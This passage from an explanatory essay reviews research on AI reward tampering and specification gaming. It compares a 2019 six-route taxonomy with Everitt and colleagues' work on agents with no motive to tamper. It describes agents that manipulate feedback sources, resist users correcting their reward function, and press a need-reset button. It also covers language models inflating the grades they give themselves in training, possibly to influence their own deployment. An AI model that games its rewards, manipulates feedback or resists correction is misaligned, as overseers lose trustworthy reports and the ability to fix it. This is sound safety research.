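A defender of the conjecture could reply that the designers' specification includes the training levels as well as the reward function, and that it was flawed because those levels never showed whether the coin or the right-hand end mattered. Langosco and colleagues' results partly support this reply, since placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels helped greatly. But specification gaming requires a flaw in the reward function, and the fix didn't change that function. If any unhelpful feature of the training data counts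 as a flaw in the specification, the conjecture becomes true almost by definition.

The reply also fails for an example in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). An agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn nothing. After training on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, the agent kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. The training data contained enough information to distinguish the two goals, because the agent had received points for apples and never for shields.

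A better defence is to restrict the conjecture to agents like AIXI, which plan directly for reward. If such an agent wrongly expected a reward at the right-hand end of a level, it would find none there and revise its model. The CoinRun agent was a trained neural network that Langosco and colleagues tested without further learning, so nothing corrected its habit of running right. The 2019 paper is mostly about AIXI-like agents, and the conjecture may hold for them. But it would then have little bearing on most modern AI systems, whose behaviour comes from training. The authors could hardly have known about the later experiments, and Langosco and colleagues trace the first explicit versions of the distinction to work from 2019, the same year as the conjecture.

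Research since CoinRun has moved on to predicting and preventing goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training an agent to maximise its average reward with training it to minimise its worst expected regret, the largest gap between what it earns and what it could have earned. An agent that nearly maximises its average reward can still learn the wrong goal, because levels that expose the mistake may be too rare to affect the average much. The paper proves that this cannot happen if training minimises the worst expected regret. In grid-world tests, current regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the policy required by the theory.

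Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then gave the agents pairs of objects in 276 new combinations. In about 90 percent of held-out pairs, a simple score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. These are toy mazes, but neither of the 2019 paper's two categories explains the result, because the reward for the target was correct in both stages and the agents had no way to tamper with it.

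## How does the taxonomy relate to research on reward tampering?

Two months after the 2019 paper appeared, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter posted the first version of their longer study of reward tampering. Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna joined as authors for the final version of March 2021. They used the same kind of diagram as the camp team and covered many of the same topics, but focused mainly on how to build an agent with no motive to tamper.

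In the first version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues cite Majha and colleagues' 2019 paper, along with Everitt's doctoral thesis and his 2018 report with Hutter, as earlier work on categorising reward tampering that their analysis builds on. The final version's reference list omits the 2019 paper. Its acknowledged influence was therefore probably small, and Everitt and colleagues don't specify in the citation which idea they drew from it.

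### Two classes for six routes

The final version divides reward tampering into two classes. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the rule that computes its reward, or the rule's output. In reward-function-input tampering, the agent corrupts the information the rule uses without changing the rule itself. The six routes fit these classes fairly well, though the last two rows of the table require some interpretation.

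| Route in the 2019 paper | Class in the later paper | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward signal | Reward function tampering | Well, since the first version explicitly includes the function's output |
| 2. Reward function | Reward function tampering | Exactly |
| 3. Observation signal | Input tampering | Well, if the reward depends on the observation |
| 4. Observation function | Input tampering | Well, if the reward depends on the observation |
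| 5. Belief | Input tampering, if the reward depends on the belief | Loosely, since the first version discusses "belief tampering" separately |
| 6. Belief update function | Input tampering, if the reward depends on the belief | Loosely, since the nearest equivalent is the agent's "predictive model" |

The later definition of input tampering also settles a case the 2019 scheme left unclear, in which a cleaning robot tapes a photograph over its lens. Everitt and colleagues consider how the reward function's input relates to the facts that matter for the task. When the robot turns its head, it changes this relationship within the range its designer intended, but covering the lens pushes the relationship outside that range. Covering the lens is therefore tampering, even though the camera still accurately records what is in front of it.

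This definition complicates the 2019 paper's division between wireheading and specification gaming. In their final version, Everitt and colleagues call input tampering a specific type of specification gaming, because the agent exploits the reward function's vulnerability to false information. On that view, routes 3 and 4 are both wireheading and specification gaming.

The largest omission from the six routes is tampering with human feedback. The first version treats this as its own class, and the final version places it under reward function tampering. The agent might stop the user from giving feedback, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises its reward.

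Everitt and Hutter describe an example with three time steps. A user wants diamonds, and an expert truthfully says so at the first step, when the agent earns nothing. At each later step, the agent can collect a rock with certainty, try for a diamond with a 25% chance of success, or consult a fool who always answers "rock". It earns 1 whenever it collects what the latest feedback recommended. Trying for diamonds twice gives an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while asking the fool and then collecting a rock gives 0 + 1 = 1. A standard agent therefore asks the fool, without altering its sensors, its beliefs or the program that turns feedback into rewards.

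### What people mean by "wireheading"

The two papers also differ in vocabulary. The later paper mostly uses the term "tampering", and other writers who use "wireheading" define it in incompatible ways. Under the narrow definition in Leo Gao's *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, only route 1 would count. Gao also links input tampering to the reward function's lack of access to the whole world, a problem that can affect agents that are not embedded. That conflicts with the 2019 paper, which treats routes 3 and 4 as results of embedding.

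Africa and Ting nearly reverse Gao's choice, because they describe wireheading as tampering with the observation channel. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* applies the word to any intervention in how an agent gets its reward, which seems to include seizing a reward button in the outside world. The paper argues that an agent can't tell from its observations whether people were pleased with the state of the world or with the sending of the reward itself, since no observation could refute the second reading. Because these uses differ, a claim that a system "wireheads" means little unless one knows which part the system altered.

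### Agents with no motive to tamper

A designer could try to put the reward function out of the agent's reach by isolating or encrypting it. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this to keep working as agents become more capable, so they instead change what the agent is trying to achieve. They trace this second approach to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

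Their main example is a grid on which an agent moves rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. The reward at each step is

$$R_t=\Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t\times(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\Theta^{\text{rock}}_t\times(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The two parameters start at +1 and −1, which matches what the user wants. Each has its own tile on the grid, and stepping on that tile flips the parameter's sign. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent can reach one diamond and three rocks. Once everything is in place, each further step is worth the following:

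| Plan | Reward the agent would receive | Score under its current reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond and leave the rocks | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the rock tile and deliver everything | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

A standard agent cares about the middle column, so it flips the tile. The proposed agent uses the right-hand column and leaves the tile alone. The difference comes down to one subscript. If the agent is choosing an action at step $t$ and planning until step $m$, the two agents maximise

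$$\text{standard: }\sum_{k=t+1}^{m}R(S_k;\Theta_k)\qquad\qquad\text{proposed: }\sum_{k=t+1}^{m}R(S_k;\Theta_t)$$

where $S_k$ is the state of the world at a later step $k$. The standard agent scores each future state with the reward function it will have by then. The proposed agent scores them all with the one it has now, so it gains nothing directly from changing the later ones.

If somebody changes the reward function halfway through, the agent may carry rocks into the goal area and then carry them out again. An agent can deal with this possibility in two ways.

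This agent knows that its later self will follow whatever reward function it has by then, so it can plan around changes to that function. If the rock tile flips, its later self will fill the goal area with rocks, which is worth −2 under its current reward function. The agent therefore stays off the tile and has a reason to stop anyone else from flipping it. This helps protect against accidents and intruders, but the agent may also resist a user who is trying to correct a mistake in the reward function.

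Alternatively, the agent can ignore future changes to its reward function and plan as if the present one will always apply. This agent has no reason to flip the tile or guard it, so it lets the user make corrections. But it also does nothing to avoid changing its own goals by accident. If the rock tile lies on the shortest path to the diamond, the agent will walk across it and start collecting rocks.

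An agent that tolerates correction can also do damage that later correction won't undo. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The agent may predict that the user wants only a million diamonds and that the user will then try to change its reward function. It starts the process anyway, because its current reward function values every extra diamond. Tolerating correction is therefore a fairly weak safety property.

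The same method deals with the fool. An agent that judges its plans by the feedback it already has gives the rock plan a score of 0, because the expert said "diamond". Everitt and Hutter also describe an agent that treats feedback as evidence about a fixed preference, so it learns nothing from a fool who gives the same answer whatever the user wants. In another of their designs, the agent considers what feedback it would have received if it had followed a known safe policy. In both of these designs, the agent needs a good enough model of where feedback comes from.

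These results rest on several assumptions:

- The agent can ask its reward function to score any state without going there. This is usually feasible because the function is a computer program.
- The reward function must score the rocks and diamonds themselves, not the setting of its own parameters.
- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other parties can read the agent's code and respond to it, in which case changing its goals might help it strike a bargain.
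- Time comes in discrete steps, and the agent has well-defined channels for actions and observations, as in the 2019 paper.

Even if all of these hold, the user still has to specify a good reward function. An agent that follows a bad one won't do what the user wants, even without tampering.

In the comments below Gao's post, one commenter argues that judging plans by a current value model solves all the forms of tampering. Another replies that nothing prevents such a model from giving a high value to futures in which the agent has tampered. The reply seems right for systems that learn their values through training. The rocks-and-diamonds agent is safe because its current function gives rocks a negative score, but no one can read a neural network's values so easily.

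### Can beliefs be a safe basis for reward?

The method doesn't transfer easily to sensors. A designer can give the agent its reward function as a program, but nobody can write down the full relationship between the world and a camera image. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a second grid, where the agent sees only four nearby tiles. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special tile, like a picture taped to the lens. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear when the agent looks at the goal area, so it gets the most reward by filling its whole view with fakes and then going there.

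In principle, the reward function could depend on the agent's whole history and reward only the right sequence of moves, which on this grid is one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping. But a designer who knew that sequence could program it directly. Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world is a more practical remedy, but it raises the same doubt that Majha and colleagues had about routes 5 and 6.

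An agent's predictive model turns actions and observations into beliefs and forecasts. Whether the agent has a motive to influence this model again depends on whether it uses its present or its future standards. Under Claim 8 in the final version, an agent that plans around future changes may have a motive to preserve the model. For example, its reward function might read the numbers (0.9, 0.1) as 90 percent confidence that the goal area contains a diamond. If a new model reversed the order, the same numbers would mean 10 percent, and the later agent would pursue the wrong outcome. Under Claim 9, an agent that ignores future changes has no motive to influence its future model. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and the predictive model is private.

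As with the cleaning robot, an agent that uses its current beliefs to score each plan gains nothing from a plan to edit those beliefs. Everitt and Hutter explain that to build an agent that has an incentive to tamper with its beliefs, one would have to make it predict its own future mental states and reward those states. An agent that maximises the future values of $r_t$ in the 2019 equation $r_t=R_t(b_t)$ fits this description, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

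Belief-based reward has limits even for an agent that judges plans by its current beliefs. The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can seek out beliefs that the function interprets incorrectly. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is going well. In an appendix to their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter had already shown that basing a utility function on states doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid self-delusion, because some utility functions directly favour it.

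Whether a system has an incentive to fool its model of the world also depends on which parts of the system count as the agent. In practice, the planner, the part that searches for good plans, often finds plans that exploit errors in the model. Everitt and Hutter say this is compatible with their result, which is about the planner and the model together. The planner alone treats the model as part of its environment and may well have an incentive to fool it. Everitt and Hutter expect this failure to be less dangerous than the others because it usually makes the system ineffective.

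### What the 2019 arrows can show

All three agents on the first grid can step on the rock tile, and their actions have the same physical effects, but only the standard agent has an incentive to flip it. Everitt and Hutter needed two diagrams to describe the agent that ignores future changes, one for how the world works and one for what the agent assumes when it plans.

The arrows in the 2019 graphs mainly show what an agent's actions can affect. Whether the agent has a motive to tamper with its reward also depends on what it is maximising. Majha and colleagues assume an agent like AIXI, which maximises the rewards it will receive. Even for that agent, a path to the reward doesn't prove a motive. If the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, the agent gains nothing by rewriting it, but the graph is the same. The six routes are therefore more useful as a list of places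 to check for tampering than as predictions that it will happen.

### When learning goes wrong without a motive

Motives are an imperfect guide to what trained systems will do. Everitt and Hutter say their analysis describes behaviour in the limit of increasing capability, and that real behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and chance. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found a case in which small agents abandoned a task even though their reward gave them no reason to.

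In the main test, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had three artificial needs, for exploring, grasping objects and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and could grow over time, and the agent earned extra reward for reducing them. Metoyer measured the total need, $D$, as the sum of their squares, so it started at $3\times0.5^2=0.75$. In some runs, the agent could press a button that reset all three needs to zero.

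The button looks like an unlimited source of reward, but it isn't. The reward at each step is the fall in $D$, and growing needs produce negative rewards. Over an episode of $T$ steps, everything in between cancels out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\leq 0.75$$

An agent that never finishes the task can therefore earn at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each environment and found that an agent could earn more than this by finishing the task in every one. The best plans pressed the button once or twice and still reached the goal. Yet agents with the button solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second environment, agents solved the task in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

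Metoyer cites both 2019 papers but follows Everitt and colleagues in calling this behaviour input tampering, because the button changes the needs that the reward function reads. None of the taxonomy's six routes fits exactly, since the needs are neither an observation of the outside world nor a belief about it. The trained agents' choices also stayed close to random, so they look more like agents that never began to learn than like determined reward seekers. A penalty of 0.1 per press got the agents back to the task in every run of one setting. That is encouraging, but a designer has to know about the button to penalise pressing it.

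### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested something closer to current AI practice, where developers often use a model's assessments of its own work in training. They cite the 2019 paper as part of a mostly theoretical literature with few experiments. Their own theory is simple. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, a manipulating action always earns 1, and honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$. If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, manipulating now beats working now and behaving optimally afterwards by at least

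$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r_{\text{task}}$$

This is correct, but most of the conclusion follows from the assumption that a perfect manipulation is available everywhere and carries no penalty. The experiment is more informative about whether training would lead a model to such manipulation.

They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference text. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions. In the control condition, the reward was the external score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward.

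The effect was clearest for summaries. When Llama's grades set its reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation (the average grade minus the average accuracy) reached about 0.92 on summaries but only 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic, but it still got about 75 percent of the answers right.

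In the honest condition, where a high grade earned nothing, inflation on summaries was still about 0.55, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. Africa and Ting attribute the rest to overconfidence. Part of it may also come from the measure, since even a good summary can share few words with the reference, and a model that gives it a middling grade then appears to be inflating.

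This is closest to route 1 of the six, because the number the model writes becomes its reward directly. But the designers chose to make that grade the reward, so the model didn't have to break into anything. The rule worked as written, and one could also call the result specification gaming. The blue tile in the 2019 simulations had a similar problem.

The experiment also can't show whether a model would find such a channel by itself, or whether these models understood what they were exploiting. The training method makes outputs more likely after they earn a high reward, so a model can drift towards high grades without planning to. Africa and Ting acknowledge that larger models might resist exploiting the channel or might exploit it more subtly. They also warn that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because it could inflate its grades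 to influence whether people deploy it.

Metoyer cites some evidence from Denison and colleagues that language models trained in environments they could game can go on to tamper with their own reward. In the terms of the 2019 paper, such a model starts with specification gaming and ends with wireheading. By contrast, Metoyer describes Çağatan and Zhao's finding as specification gaming. They found that further training in text versions of the safety gridworlds locked language-model agents into locally rewarding strategies before the agents had discovered safer ones.
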